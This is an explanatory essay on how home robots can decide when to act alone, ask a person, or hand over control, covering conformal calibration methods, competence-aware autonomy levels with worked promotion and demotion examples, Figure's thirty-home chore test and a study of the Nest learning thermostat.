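One kitchen example shows how a confident guess can count as a success. The counter held a Sprite, a Coke and a bag of crisps, and the robot was told to put the soda in the drawer, although there were two drawers. KnowNo kept only the option of putting the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the person wanted. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers. In their scenarios the person was equally likely to mean either drawer, so a robot that always chose the top one without asking would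 be wrong half the time.

An average over situations can also fail to protect an unusual household. Suppose the program keeps the correct option for 95% of clear instructions and 55% of vague ones. If a quarter of the calibration instructions are vague, the average is 85%, but it falls to 65% for a family whose instructions are vague three quarters of the time.

One possible response is to calibrate on the dangerous cases separately. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) describes a program that rewrites the instructions given to a VLA model. Rewriting sometimes makes the robot perform worse, and the program sets its threshold using only past cases in which this happened. This limits the share of harmful cases that get through, however rare they are. A home robot could do the same for situations in which its preferred action would be dangerous, but researchers would first have to collect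 enough of those situations. A 1% limit would require at least 99.

### How many cases a strict guarantee needs

The formula for k also shows when there isn't enough data. The position k can't be higher than N, because there are only N scores to choose from. This means that

ε ≥ 1 / (N + 1)

Labelling ten situations a day for two weeks gives 140 cases, which can't support a permitted error below 1/141, or about 0.7%. For any smaller permitted error, the program has to keep every option, so the robot always asks for help. A permitted error of 0.1% requires at least 999 cases.

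The stricter rule requires more calibration examples. If the cut-off is the highest score in the calibration set, the chance that a set of N examples misses the target is (1 − ε)^N, which must be 1% or less.

| Permitted error | Fewest cases, on average over calibration sets | Fewest cases, with 99% assurance for one set | Time to collect the latter at ten a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | 29 | 3 days |
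| 5% | 19 | 90 | 9 days |
| 1% | 99 | 459 | 46 days |
| 0.1% | 999 | 4,603 | 15 months |

With 95% assurance, the last row would need 2,995 cases, the same number as in the bound for error-free trials, because the algebra is the same.

These are the smallest numbers that give any cut-off, and that cut-off may not be useful. With exactly 999 cases, it is the worst score among them. If the model gave the correct option a probability of 0.001 in one odd case, the program would keep every option with at least that probability, and the robot would ask for help with nearly everything.

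Labelling the cases is relatively quick. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half for 400 single-step cases and four hours for 400 multi-step ones, or roughly 14 and 36 seconds each. But they generated their scenarios from templates, while a family has to wait for real situations to come up, and someone has to tell the robot what they wanted each time.

### Acting, asking, or handing over the controls

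In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) addressed KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their robot generates ten possible movement sequences and uses a learned simulator to predict how each would turn out. One language model describes the predicted outcomes in words ("the robot puts the cup in the left bin"), and another compares them with the instruction. The list of options always includes "none of the above".

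Conformal prediction again decides which options to keep, and the result determines what happens next:

- If one movement remains, the robot performs it.
- If several options remain, it asks the person what they meant.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over the controls.

A person who says "put the block in the hole on my dominant-hand side" might be left-handed, while all ten of the robot's movements lead to the right-hand hole. KnowNo could ask which hole the person meant, but it couldn't detect that the robot can't reach the left one.

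Yuan and colleagues used 80 calibration cases, half of them ambiguous, and a target of 85%. They tested the robot on 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions per task. When the task was to put a cup in one of two bins, using an uncalibrated language model to choose movements raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over the basic robot. Adding calibration and questions raised it by another 15 points, or three more successes in 20 trials.

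The researchers then trained the robot on the corrections people made when they took over. This raised success on ambiguous instructions by a further 15 points in both physical tasks. Because the training changed the robot's behavior, the researchers had to calibrate again.

The method also required little human effort, which the researchers measured as the share of steps a person supplied. In the cup task, people supplied 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked whenever several copies of its control model disagreed. In a block-insertion task, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. But a question counted as one step however long the person took to answer, so in a run of 200 steps, one question would add only half a percentage point. This measure is reasonable for comparing a quick answer with steering a robot arm, but a family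 may care more about how often the robot interrupts them.

The robot is guaranteed to pick the right one of the three responses at the chosen rate, provided that the descriptions match what the movements would actually do. If the simulator predicts that a cup will land upright but the cup tips over, the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Calibrating on whole tasks

A more direct approach is to let the robot run whole tasks and count the failures. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) did this in simulation. Their program, R2-VLA, estimates how far the robot's next movement is from the one an expert would make. If the estimate is above a threshold, an expert supplies the movement instead.

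To choose the threshold, the researchers run the calibration tasks once with each candidate and count the failures. They accept a candidate only if so few failures would be very unlikely if the true failure rate were the highest the user permits. They then use the accepted candidate with which the robot needs the least help.

Suppose the user permits a failure rate of 20%, and the researchers compare 20 thresholds on 200 calibration tasks. To keep the chance of accepting any bad threshold below 10%, they test each one with a 0.5% chance of wrongly accepting it. A robot with a true failure rate of 20% would fail 40 of the 200 tasks on average, and the chance that it would fail 25 or fewer is below 0.5%. So a threshold passes if the robot fails at most 25 tasks, or 12.5%.

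KnowNo's guarantee covers misunderstood instructions, while R2-VLA's also covers physical failures such as dropped cups. R2-VLA met its target in 11 of 12 combinations of control model and task suite, and in the twelfth it achieved 78.9% against a target of 80%.

The targets were modest, though, at 35% to 80% task success, and the help was substantial, with the expert supplying 14% to 66% of the movements. With the most successful of the three control models, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0%, while the expert supplied 49% of the movements. Asking equally often at random moments gave 65.5%, so the program's timing was better than chance. But a household with this robot would share the controls with someone like a 1X Expert, which is a much bigger commitment than answering a few questions. The guarantee also applies to the robot and expert together, so it doesn't limit executed error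 either.

Calibration would be a problem at home. Testing 20 thresholds on 200 tasks requires 4,000 runs, which is easy in simulation but would take almost 11 years at one dishwasher load a day. R2-VLA also needs new calibration runs every time it adds the expert's corrections to its memory, because the corrections change its behaviour. In the simulated tests, though, it succeeded more often and asked for help less often as corrections accumulated.

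### When the person or the home changes

All of these guarantees require new situations to resemble those used for calibration. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists reasons they may stop doing so: changes in the surroundings, the operator's behaviour or the sensors, and wear in the robot itself. A home robot used for years will probably encounter all of them.

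A robot can also cause the change. If it becomes more cautious after calibration, it encounters different situations from those it was calibrated on. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses a version of this by adjusting its bounds for the effect of updated safety margins.

Another approach is to keep recalibrating during use. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, developed a method for a robot that is still learning from a person. The robot predicts the next movement and puts a range around it that should contain the movement the person would make. Whenever the person gives feedback, the program updates the width of the range, q:

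new q = q + (γ / p)(err − α)

In this formula, err is 1 for a miss (the person's movement was outside the range) and 0 for a hit (it was inside), α is the permitted share of misses, γ is the step size, and p is the chance of getting feedback at that moment. With α = 0.1, a step size of 10 mm and constant feedback, a miss widens the range by 9 mm and a hit narrows it by 1 mm. These changes balance when one movement in ten is a miss. If feedback comes only a fifth of the time, each adjustment is five times as large. When the range gets too wide, the robot asks for help.

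In the long run, the share of misses approaches α even if the person changes their habits, which none of the fixed cut-offs can guarantee. But the share can still exceed α for a week or more, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robots work for a limited time. The guarantee also covers only whether the robot's range contains the person's movement, not whether the task succeeds.

In simulation, a robot learned to put a cup in one place, and then the simulated person started wanting it somewhere else. The person's share of the work immediately rose from about 20%, the rate at which they stepped in unasked, to about 60%. With the method that relies on disagreement between copies of the control model, the person's share stayed near 30%, and the robot took longer to learn the new place. When the preference changed, 40% of the person's movements fell outside the range under the new method,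 compared with 100% under the old one.

The extra questions helped a physical robot too. It had learned from 50 demonstrations to wipe a line off a whiteboard with straight strokes. While the person kept to straight strokes, the robot's uncertainty never got high enough to trigger a question. When the person switched to a zigzag, the robot asked for more help than two of the three rival methods and learned a clearer zigzag than they did.

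The method had no clear advantage when the surroundings changed instead of the person. In a simulated test where the robot started from a new position, it did about as well as the older methods. Its strength is detecting when people want something different, and its requests for help come in bursts. A robot that had hardly asked for help in months could need it for more than half of its movements in the week when someone else takes over the washing-up.

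## Autonomy granted task by task from human approvals

Each time a person answers a robot's question or stops it during a chore, they show what they would let it do. A robot can collect these responses and use them to earn permission for one kind of task at a time. Weston's suggestion stage would need something like this, and robotics researchers have worked out the details.

*Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2014) describes an early form of this approach, which Chernova and Veloso developed in 2009. A person demonstrates a task, and a classifier learns which action fits each situation and gives a confidence for each choice. If the confidence is above a learned threshold, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration. If it acts incorrectly, the person demonstrates the correct action. Each demonstration raises the robot's confidence in similar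 situations, so it asks less often over time.

A robot can learn what to do from a demonstration, whereas an approval only confirms that its plan was acceptable. But demonstrations take more effort, and corrections come after the mistake, so a robot that is confidently wrong about a pan of hot oil will tip it before anyone corrects it. Competence-aware systems, which Connor Basich, Shlomo Zilberstein and colleagues have developed since 2020, add two steps between asking for a demonstration and acting alone.

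### Four levels of autonomy

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, use these levels:

- Level 0: the person does the action.
- Level 1: the robot proposes the action and waits for approval.
- Level 2: the robot acts while a person watches, ready to take over.
- Level 3: the robot acts with nobody watching.

A level applies to one action in one kind of situation, so a robot could wipe tiles at level 3 and a rug at level 1. The designers decide which levels the robot may use at first, with tighter limits where a failure would be more serious. Some limits, such as legal ones, are permanent, and others can loosen with experience.

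At level 1 the person approves or refuses, and at level 2 they override the robot or leave it alone. The system uses these responses to estimate how likely each one is in a given situation. The simplest estimate would be a proportion, so eight approvals out of ten proposals would give 80%. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) uses random forests, which combine many decision trees and can apply what the robot learned in one situation to similar ones.

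The planner then chooses an action and a level together, looking for the lowest total cost. One simulation, of a self-driving car, used these costs:

| Level | Cost of the person's effort | Extra cost if the person objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0, person acts | 10 | none |
| 1, approval first | 2 | 3 |
| 2, supervised | 1 | 10 |
| 3, unsupervised | 0 | none, because nobody is watching |

If the person overrides the robot with probability p, acting under supervision has a cost of 1 + 10p, plus the cost of the action itself. At p = 5%, that is 1.5. Supervision has a lower cost than having the person do the job unless they override more than 90% of the time. This comparison is sensible only if every override comes in time. Suppose that one supervised attempt in 20 to move a pan of hot oil ends in a burn, with a cost of 200. The cost of supervision is then at least 11, which is higher than the cost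 of having the person do the job, so the person should move the pan.

Level 3 takes no effort from the person, so the planner chooses it whenever the robot has permission, unless its model of the task predicts a serious failure. The robot must ask the person before moving up a level, and it can move up only one level at a time. In the 2022 simulations, a program stood in for the person and allowed level 3 if the estimated chance of an override was below 15%, or below 5% for a more dangerous manoeuvre. By the cost formula for thresholds, 15% makes sense only if an unsupervised error is less than about seven times as bad as deferring.

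The published rule for changing permissions only adds levels. The planner can still choose a lower permitted level, for example if overrides at level 2 become more frequent. But the car simulation assumed that nobody overrides at level 3, so a robot that started to fail at that level would receive no feedback that could change its choice of level. A home robot needs a separate rule for removing permissions.

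### Results in simulation

The 2020 study simulated a robot delivering packages on a campus. It had to cross roads and go through doors, and the meaning of a door's colour changed from building to building, so it had to learn from a person's responses which doors it could open alone. At first it had permission for level 3 only where there was no obstacle. With the same delivery repeated in every episode, its use of the four levels changed as follows:

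| Share of actions | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person acts | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Approval first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

The two middle levels turned out to be temporary. By episode 150, the robot either acted alone or left the action to the person.

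Basich and colleagues measured how often the robot used the level of autonomy it would choose if it knew exactly how the person would respond. After about 275 responses, it used that level in nearly 100% of the situations it still encountered. With random deliveries, it took about 375 responses to reach a similar figure for the whole campus. A simulated car that had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane reached almost 90% with fewer than 60 responses.

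At ten responses a day, collecting 275 would take about four weeks, which many households could tolerate. But the campus had only two kinds of obstacle, and a robot can fail in many more ways in a kitchen.

The 2022 study used simulated people who followed fixed rules in 80%, 90% or 100% of their responses and answered at random otherwise. The car reached the best level in every situation it could encounter with all of them, although the least consistent person had to give roughly twice as many responses. These figures measure whether the car learned what a simulated person would allow, not how many accidents it would have.

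### When the robot is sure to find the right level

Basich and colleagues prove that such a system will eventually use the best level in every situation, on these conditions:

- Every combination of situation and action keeps coming up.
- The person usually gives the same response to the same question, and the probabilities behind their responses don't change.
- The robot can reach the best level one step at a time, through levels the person would allow.

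"Eventually" means in the limit of endless experience, so the proof does not establish how many responses the robot needs before it is safe. The first condition is also hard to meet at home because some events are rare. If someone drops a jar of beetroot on the carpet once every three years, the robot will learn very little about such spills.

The best level also depends on the person. The researchers point out that the system is only as competent as the person believes it to be. A nervous owner can keep a capable robot at level 1 for years, while a trusting owner can let a clumsy one reach level 3. The second case would count as a success under the proof, as long as the robot's own model of the task didn't predict the failures.

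### What an approval is worth

People can approve proposals without reading them. Suppose 80% of a robot's proposals are good, and a person who reads a proposal always judges it correctly. If they read every proposal, they approve 80%. If they read half and approve the rest out of habit, they approve 90%, and if they read one in ten, they approve 98%. Collecting more approvals doesn't help, because the measured approval rate gets closer to the inflated figure, not to 80%.

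A robot maker could estimate the size of this effect by mixing in some deliberately bad proposals, which the robot would never carry out. If a is the overall approval rate for genuine proposals and m is the share of bad ones that the person approves, the share of genuine proposals that are good is

g = (a − m) / (1 − m)

If the person approves 90% of the robot's proposals and five of ten planted bad ones, then g, the share of the robot's proposals that are good, is 80%. But ten planted proposals are too few for a precise estimate. The true m, the share of bad proposals the person approves, could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%, which puts g between a little under 50% and almost 90%. The formula also assumes that the person approves every good proposal and catches the robot's real mistakes as often as the planted ones, although planted mistakes may be easier to spot.

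At level 2, the system learns from silence as well as from overrides, but a person may be silent because they weren't looking. *Effective Human-in-the-loop Control Handover via Confidence-Aware Autonomy*, by Crockett, Ruvane and colleagues, describes a small experiment in which seven participants supervised a simulated robot dog looking for tennis balls in a maze while they played a card-matching game on another screen. In one two-minute round, they had to notice for themselves when the robot needed help. In the other, the robot stopped and beeped when its confidence was low.

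The robot found an average of 24.0 balls when it asked for help and 19.3 when participants had to notice that it needed help. Participants also matched more cards when it asked (19.1 compared with 16.9), but that difference could easily be chance. The researchers observed that people who concentrated on the cards left the robot stuck for longer. They didn't count how often people let a bad action pass, and a study of seven people using a simulator couldn't show how often that would happen in homes. Still, if two minutes of a card game can distract a supervisor, an hour of cooking dinner probably can too.

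The researchers had deliberately trained the robot only until about 92% of its choices were good. In simulation, its best confidence measure flagged 83% of the bad choices and 9% of the good ones. Because good choices were so much more common, more than half of the robot's requests for help would be unnecessary.

People also disagree about when to intervene. Basich and colleagues analysed when two safety drivers braked or accelerated to override a real self-driving prototype. One feature of the situation was associated with slightly fewer overrides of a certain type by one driver (a correlation of −0.15) and more by the other (0.26). In a home, one parent might be happy for the robot to wipe the wooden table while the other stops it every time. A system that pools their responses would wrongly estimate that each parent accepts this about half the time.

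*Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) addressed this by including who is available to help, and how busy they are, in the system's description of the situation. In a simulation of a drone that takes photographs with help from a sometimes busy operator, the new version used the best level of autonomy in 100% of situations, compared with 78% for the original system. In a delivery simulation, the original also asked for help about twice as often as the new version. But the new version needs information about the operator's state, and a home robot can probably identify which parent is in the room more easily than whether that parent is paying attention.

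Even one consistent person can seem erratic to a robot that doesn't know their reasons. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can push doors open but not pull them. If the robot can't tell the two kinds apart, a person who approves only the push doors seems to answer at random. Their system looks for situations where it can't predict the person's response, then tests whether information it has but doesn't use, such as the weather, would improve the prediction. With this method, a simulated car reached the best level of autonomy in nearly all the situations it encountered with fewer than 50 responses. Without it, the car often handed over control unnecessarily.

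An approval at level 1 also comes before the robot moves, so someone who agrees that it should wipe up the milk hasn't seen whether it will wring out the cloth or knock over the glass. In KnowNo's kitchen test, the robot sometimes had the right plan but failed to carry it out. Competence-aware systems rely on the person already knowing enough about the robot to stop any action it can't perform, but a new owner is unlikely to know that much. Approvals should therefore count as evidence about whether the robot chose the right chore, and only supervised attempts should count as evidence about whether it can complete the task.

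### Checking the assumptions behind a skill

A robot can also check for signs that it might fail that the person hasn't noticed. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that every robot skill depends on assumptions. A wiping skill might assume that the floor is level, the cloth is damp, the arm moves as far as the motors command, and the spill contains no broken glass.

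The designers list these assumptions and write a small program to check each one, along with others that track progress on the task. While the robot works, it records the results and compares them with those from its past attempts. It then adjusts its usual performance estimate up or down and compares the new estimate with the required standard. If the cloth keeps slipping and the wet patch isn't shrinking, the estimate should fall before the robot finishes.

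Cao and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots navigating and a real one arranging blocks on a table. In some tests, they changed the surroundings or the hardware partway through. They report accurate predictions of performance for all three robots. The tasks were much simpler than most housework, and the checks cover only the assumptions the designers thought of. Writing the checks also takes time that could be spent improving the robot's wiping.

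*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes a related approach that scores several parts of a robot's decision-making separately. The factors include how well it understood the command, how good its model of the situation is and how it performed in the past. Cao and colleagues object that nobody has a systematic way to find all the relevant factors and combine them into an overall confidence, which is also a problem for Weston's five-factor index.

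### Noticing that no known goal fits

Sometimes the robot misidentifies what the person is trying to do. A robot that can recognize only two goals, setting the table and clearing it, will interpret everything the person does as one or the other.

Ordinary probabilities make this worse because they have to add up to 1 over the known goals. Suppose a person's movements would have a probability of 0.001 if they were setting the table and 0.00001 if they were clearing it. Neither goal explains the movements well, but if both were equally likely at the start, the robot gives setting the table a probability of 99%.

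Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, measure how well each goal explains the movements by itself. Their setting is a robot arm that a person steers with some help from the robot. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the score from becoming infinite, the score for a goal is

β = (t × k) / (2 × extra cost)

Here t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of directions the person can control, and the extra cost is how much worse the person's path is than the best path to that goal. After ten steps with three directions, an extra cost of 5 gives β = 3 and an extra cost of 30 gives β = 0.5. The person's share of the control is 1/β, capped at 1, so the robot supplies two thirds of the movement in the first case and none in the second. If every known goal scores below a threshold, the robot asks for demonstrations of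 the new goal.

Eleven people tried this by controlling a simulated arm with a keyboard. When they aimed for a goal that was new to the robot, or tried to pour from a cup, an older method pulled the arm towards a known goal and they had to work against it. With the new method, they made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys, and did about as well as they did without help. After five demonstrations of each new task, the robot could help with those too. The participants were mostly young men with technical backgrounds, and the researchers warn that a very clumsy user could look like someone with a new goal. In a home, such users would include small children and people with tremor.

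### Wiping spills: promotion, an error and demotion

Suppose a household with toddlers has one spill a day, and a botched wipe with nobody watching is 20 times as bad as having to watch the robot wipe up the spill. By the cost formula, the robot should work alone only if it botches fewer than 5% of wipes.

The robot starts at level 1 and proposes 20 wipes. The parents approve all 18 on hard floors and refuse both on the rug. Wiping the rug stays at level 1, and wiping hard floors moves up to level 2. Eighteen approvals show only that the parents would refuse fewer than about 15% of such proposals, but that is enough for level 2, where someone still watches.

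At level 2, the robot needs 59 wipes in a row without an error before the 95% upper bound on its error rate falls below 5%. It reaches 59 after two months, the parents agree, and it moves up to level 3. It wipes up nine more spills alone without trouble, but on the tenth it spreads red wine across the kitchen.

The robot now has one error in 69 attempts, and the upper bound on its error rate is 6.7%. It immediately goes back to level 2, losing the permission it earned with 59 error-free wipes. To get the bound below 5% again, it needs 24 more supervised wipes without an error, for a total of 93 attempts.

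This rule can react too slowly when the robot has a long record of success. If the robot makes one error after 300 successful wipes, the upper bound on its error rate is only 1.6%, so it keeps its permission. That is fine if the error was bad luck, but something may have changed, such as a new polish that makes the floor slippery.

Suppose that the robot botches 1% of wipes normally and 30% if something has changed, and that before the error there was a 5% chance of such a change. The expected error rate was then about 2.5%, and working alone had an expected cost of 0.49 per spill, less than the cost of watching. After one error, the chance that something has changed is

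(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 61%

The expected error rate is now 19%, and letting the robot work alone has an expected loss of about 3.8 per spill. The parents should go back to watching, however good the robot's old record is. One clean wipe afterwards lowers the chance that something has changed only from 61% to 53%. Errors are rare for a robot that normally works well, so one error is much stronger evidence than one success, and demotion should need less evidence than promotion.

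Whether the robot may act alone also depends on the cost of an error. If a botched wipe cost only 2, the expected cost after the error would be 0.38, and the robot could carry on alone. When a botched wipe costs 20, a needless demotion means the parents supervise 24 wipes at a cost of 1 each, for a total of 24. A robot that really has started to botch 30% of its wipes would reach the same expected cost in four unsupervised spills.

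An assumption check could trigger demotion even sooner. If the wheels slip more than they did in any supervised wipe, the robot can ask someone to watch before it spreads any wine.

Demotion also depends on someone finding out about the error, and at level 3 nobody is there. The parents could watch a random one in ten of the unsupervised wipes. If the robot started botching 30% of them, the parents would catch it after 33 wipes on average, about ten of them botched. Watching half the wipes would reduce this to about seven, two of them botched, but would take up half the time the robot was supposed to save.

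## When homes differ: a thirty-home robot test and a learning thermostat

All the wipes in that example took place in one kitchen. A maker would rather combine wipes from many kitchens, because one family needs two months to collect 59 error-free wipes and sixty families need only a day. Combining them is fine if the robot does about equally well everywhere. If it does much worse in some homes, it will be allowed to work unsupervised there because of results from other homes.

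### Helix 2.5 in thirty rented homes

The best public evidence on how a robot performs in unfamiliar homes comes from a robot maker, Figure. On 17 September 2026, its chief executive announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its humanoid robot was doing chores there "without any new training" (Adcock, 2026). Helix 2.5, Figure's latest neural network, controlled the robot.

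"Without any new training" means that Figure collected no data in the 30 homes and didn't adjust the network between them. Figure had first trained the network on Index, a collection of videos of people's everyday activities. Volunteers record them with a phone app and wearable cameras, according to Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Figure then trained a separate version for each of three chores, using data from other places. The toys, towels and bedding were also new to the robot, but the beds, sofas and folding surfaces belonged to the homes.

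Figure set the scoring rules beforehand and gave no partial credit, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). The robot had one minute per toy and three minutes per towel, and the corners of a folded towel had to meet within about an inch. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial counted as a failure. For comparison, Figure ran the same trials with a network that had the same training for the chores but had not been trained on Index.

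PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) copies the counts from Figure's chart:

| Chore | Required for success | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | two pillows and both duvet corners in place, duvet smooth | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Folding towels | four towels folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying toys | all 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
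| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

(Figure's text gives 9% for the last figure, but its counts work out at 8.3%.)

The videos of people clearly helped a lot. The ranking of the chores is less informative, because the chores have different numbers of parts. If each toy or towel is an independent attempt, a 40% chance of collecting all 14 toys requires a success rate of about 94% per toy, while a 62% chance of folding all four towels requires only about 89% per towel. So the robot may well be better at picking up toys than at folding towels, and it could be quite useful to a household that doesn't mind picking up the last toy.

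新浪科技's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) quotes a less impressed rival, Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics, who pointed to the failures and said that useful work takes reliability as well as generalization. Sunday had reported that its own robot folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1% of them. At that rate, it would fold four garments in a row about 96% of the time, which is the fair figure to compare with 62%. The gap is still large, though the two companies didn't test under the same conditions.

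### What the thirty-home average leaves open

None of the accounts gives results for individual homes. There were 14 trials per home on average, or between four and five per chore, and each chore's 140 trials can't have been split evenly among 30 homes. 新浪科技 relays Figure's statement that the robot had successes in all 30 homes. Its success rate could still have been low in some homes, because a robot that succeeds only 20% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success in 14 trials.

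The missing breakdown matters for a dispute about what the 56% success rate means. Nikolai Ensslen, who founded a company that makes motion controls for robots, argued that a system with so many failures doesn't generalize at all. But a robot that succeeded 56% of the time in every home would have generalized, even though it was unreliable. The same 237 successes could also come from a robot that succeeded 95% of the time in some homes and 15% in others, which would not have generalized.

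One of Figure's comparisons supports the first reading. Infobae reports that Helix 2.5 matched the success rate of an earlier network, Helix 02, on the same chore, even though Figure had trained Helix 02 on data from the test location. If training in the home gave no advantage, unfamiliarity probably wasn't the main cause of failure. But the comparison covers only one chore and involves two different models.

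Even a full list of results by home would need careful reading. If the robot had the same 56% chance everywhere, luck alone would typically spread the results from about four successes in 14 to about 12. Differences between homes also make the average itself less certain, because trials in the same home tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by

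1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials per home and ρ is the correlation between two outcomes in the same home. With m = 14 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 2.3, and 420 trials are worth only about 180 independent ones. The margin of error on the 56% grows from about 5 to about 7 percentage points. That is tolerable. The prospect for a family that is about to buy the robot is much less certain, because the same ρ would mean that most homes have success rates anywhere between about 25% and 85%.

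The accounts don't include causes for the 183 failures either. A trial could fail because the robot was slow, because a towel was half an inch out, or because someone had to grab the robot before it hit something. Only the last is a reason to keep a person in the room. A count of safety interventions would be more useful than the success rate for deciding when a robot may act unsupervised.

The accounts also don't mention any confidence scores, so the test can't show whether the robot could have predicted which trials would fail. The chore alone is a weak guide to this, since a score that gave every bed 0.67, every set of towels 0.62 and every roomful of toys 0.40 would have an AUROC of 0.62. By the cost formula, a robot with this score should make the bed unsupervised only if a failure is less than about three times as bad as asking.

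Figure also reported that each doubling of the data from Index lowered the network's error in predicting the robot's next movement. It trained four networks of the same size on different amounts of this data, and used the results of the other three to forecast the error of the one with the most data. But a low prediction error doesn't guarantee success. In Cowling's tests on a robot arm, the model with the lowest prediction error almost never succeeded. More data may well raise the 56%, but Figure's forecast doesn't show by how much.

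Figure chose the homes, ran the trials and published the results. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody outside the company has peer-reviewed them. The reporter for 新浪科技 thought the homes in the video still looked like thirty well-lit show flats. Figure still deserves credit for publishing counts at all. When it showed Helix 02 loading a dishwasher, The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* found no data on error rates or on the number of attempts behind the footage. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the company isn't claiming to have solved the problem.

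An earlier test used far fewer homes. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence introduced *π0.5*, the control model that the VLAConf study later used in simulation. *Section 6 · what the recipe buys*, a review of the model, says that Physical Intelligence tried it in three homes that were new to the model, on chores such as cleaning the kitchen and making the bed. The model had some successes, where earlier models would have had almost none.

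Testing in three homes can show that a robot is able to work in an unfamiliar house, but three is too few to reliably find the homes where it can't. If the robot can't work in one home in five, a random sample of three will include none of those homes about half the time. A random sample of 30 will miss them all only about once in 800 tries.

### A perfectly calibrated robot that fails two homes in ten

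Suppose a robot reports a confidence of 0.90 for every chore in every home. In eight homes out of ten it succeeds 98% of the time, and in the other two it succeeds 58% of the time. If all the homes use it equally, its overall success rate is

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90

The robot is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Yet it fails 42% of the time in two homes, which account for 84% of all failures. At one chore a day, a family in either of those homes sees about 153 failures a year, while a family in one of the other homes sees about seven.

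Calculated separately for each home, the calibration gap is 0.08 in the good homes, where the robot is underconfident, and 0.32 in the bad ones, with an average of 0.128 across all the homes. The gaps cancelled out in the overall figure because the good homes were above 0.90 and the bad ones below.

The Brier score is 0.09. If the robot reported 0.98 in the good homes and 0.58 in the bad ones, the score would be 0.064. The difference, 0.026, is the variance of the success rate between homes. A maker can't see this variance in the overall score, because a robot with a 90% success rate in every home would also score 0.09.

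Suppose a failure is five times as bad as deferring, so the threshold is 0.8. The robot then acts alone in every home. Its expected loss per chore averages 0.5, half the loss from deferring, so the maker can truthfully say that the gate benefits its customers on average. But the expected loss is 0.1 in the good homes and 2.1 in the bad ones, where the families would be better off if the robot never acted alone.

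### A thermostat that learned from its owners

Figure's robot had to deal with other people's furniture but not with their habits. The Nest Learning Thermostat, a much simpler machine that went on sale in 2011, adapts to habits. It starts with no schedule, records when people turn the heating up or down, and builds a schedule from these adjustments, which it then follows. It also uses motion sensing to estimate when everyone is out. In effect, it spends almost no time making silent predictions before it starts acting on them.

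For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people who lived with a Nest thermostat, ten of whom also kept a diary for three weeks. Most liked it overall, but they found the learning less useful and less intuitive than they had expected. The thermostat could detect what people did but not why, and people had trouble understanding how it arrived at its settings. Some found workarounds for its mistakes, but these didn't always work.

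Any machine that learns by watching people is at a serious disadvantage if it doesn't know why they act as they do. If you turn the heating up because you have the flu, the adjustment looks the same as one you'd make because you always want the room warmer. A thermostat that copies the latest adjustment will overheat the house after you recover, while one that waits for several similar adjustments will be slow to adapt when your preference changes. Asking you would settle the reason for a particular evening's adjustment, but collecting more data wouldn't.

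People who share a thermostat create a similar problem. If one keeps setting it to 19 degrees and another to 22, the average is 20.5, which neither chose. A home robot has the same problem when it pools the responses of two parents who disagree.

A weekly timetable can fail to predict an irregular schedule however long the machine watches. For example, a nurse who works four days and then has four days off repeats her pattern every eight days, so over eight weeks she works on exactly half of all Mondays, half of all Tuesdays and so on. A thermostat that predicts from the day of the week will be right only half the time, even after ten years, because a weekly timetable can't represent an eight-day pattern. Patel and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their simulated households, where predictions were much worse for activities without a steady start time.

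These workarounds can inflate a readiness score. An owner who gives up correcting the thermostat, or puts on a jumper instead, leaves no corrections in the log. If the maker counts uncorrected settings as correct, the measured agreement rises as the owner loses patience. The number of corrections is therefore meaningful only if someone also asks owners whether they are satisfied.

Yang and Newman suggested that people should be able to mark an adjustment as an exception, so that the machine doesn't learn from it. They also wanted the machine to explain itself during ordinary use and to ask for people's attention only at limited moments. The first idea would be easy to add to a home robot. A parent who lets the children eat on the sofa one evening could tell the robot it was an exception, and the robot would leave that evening out of its record.

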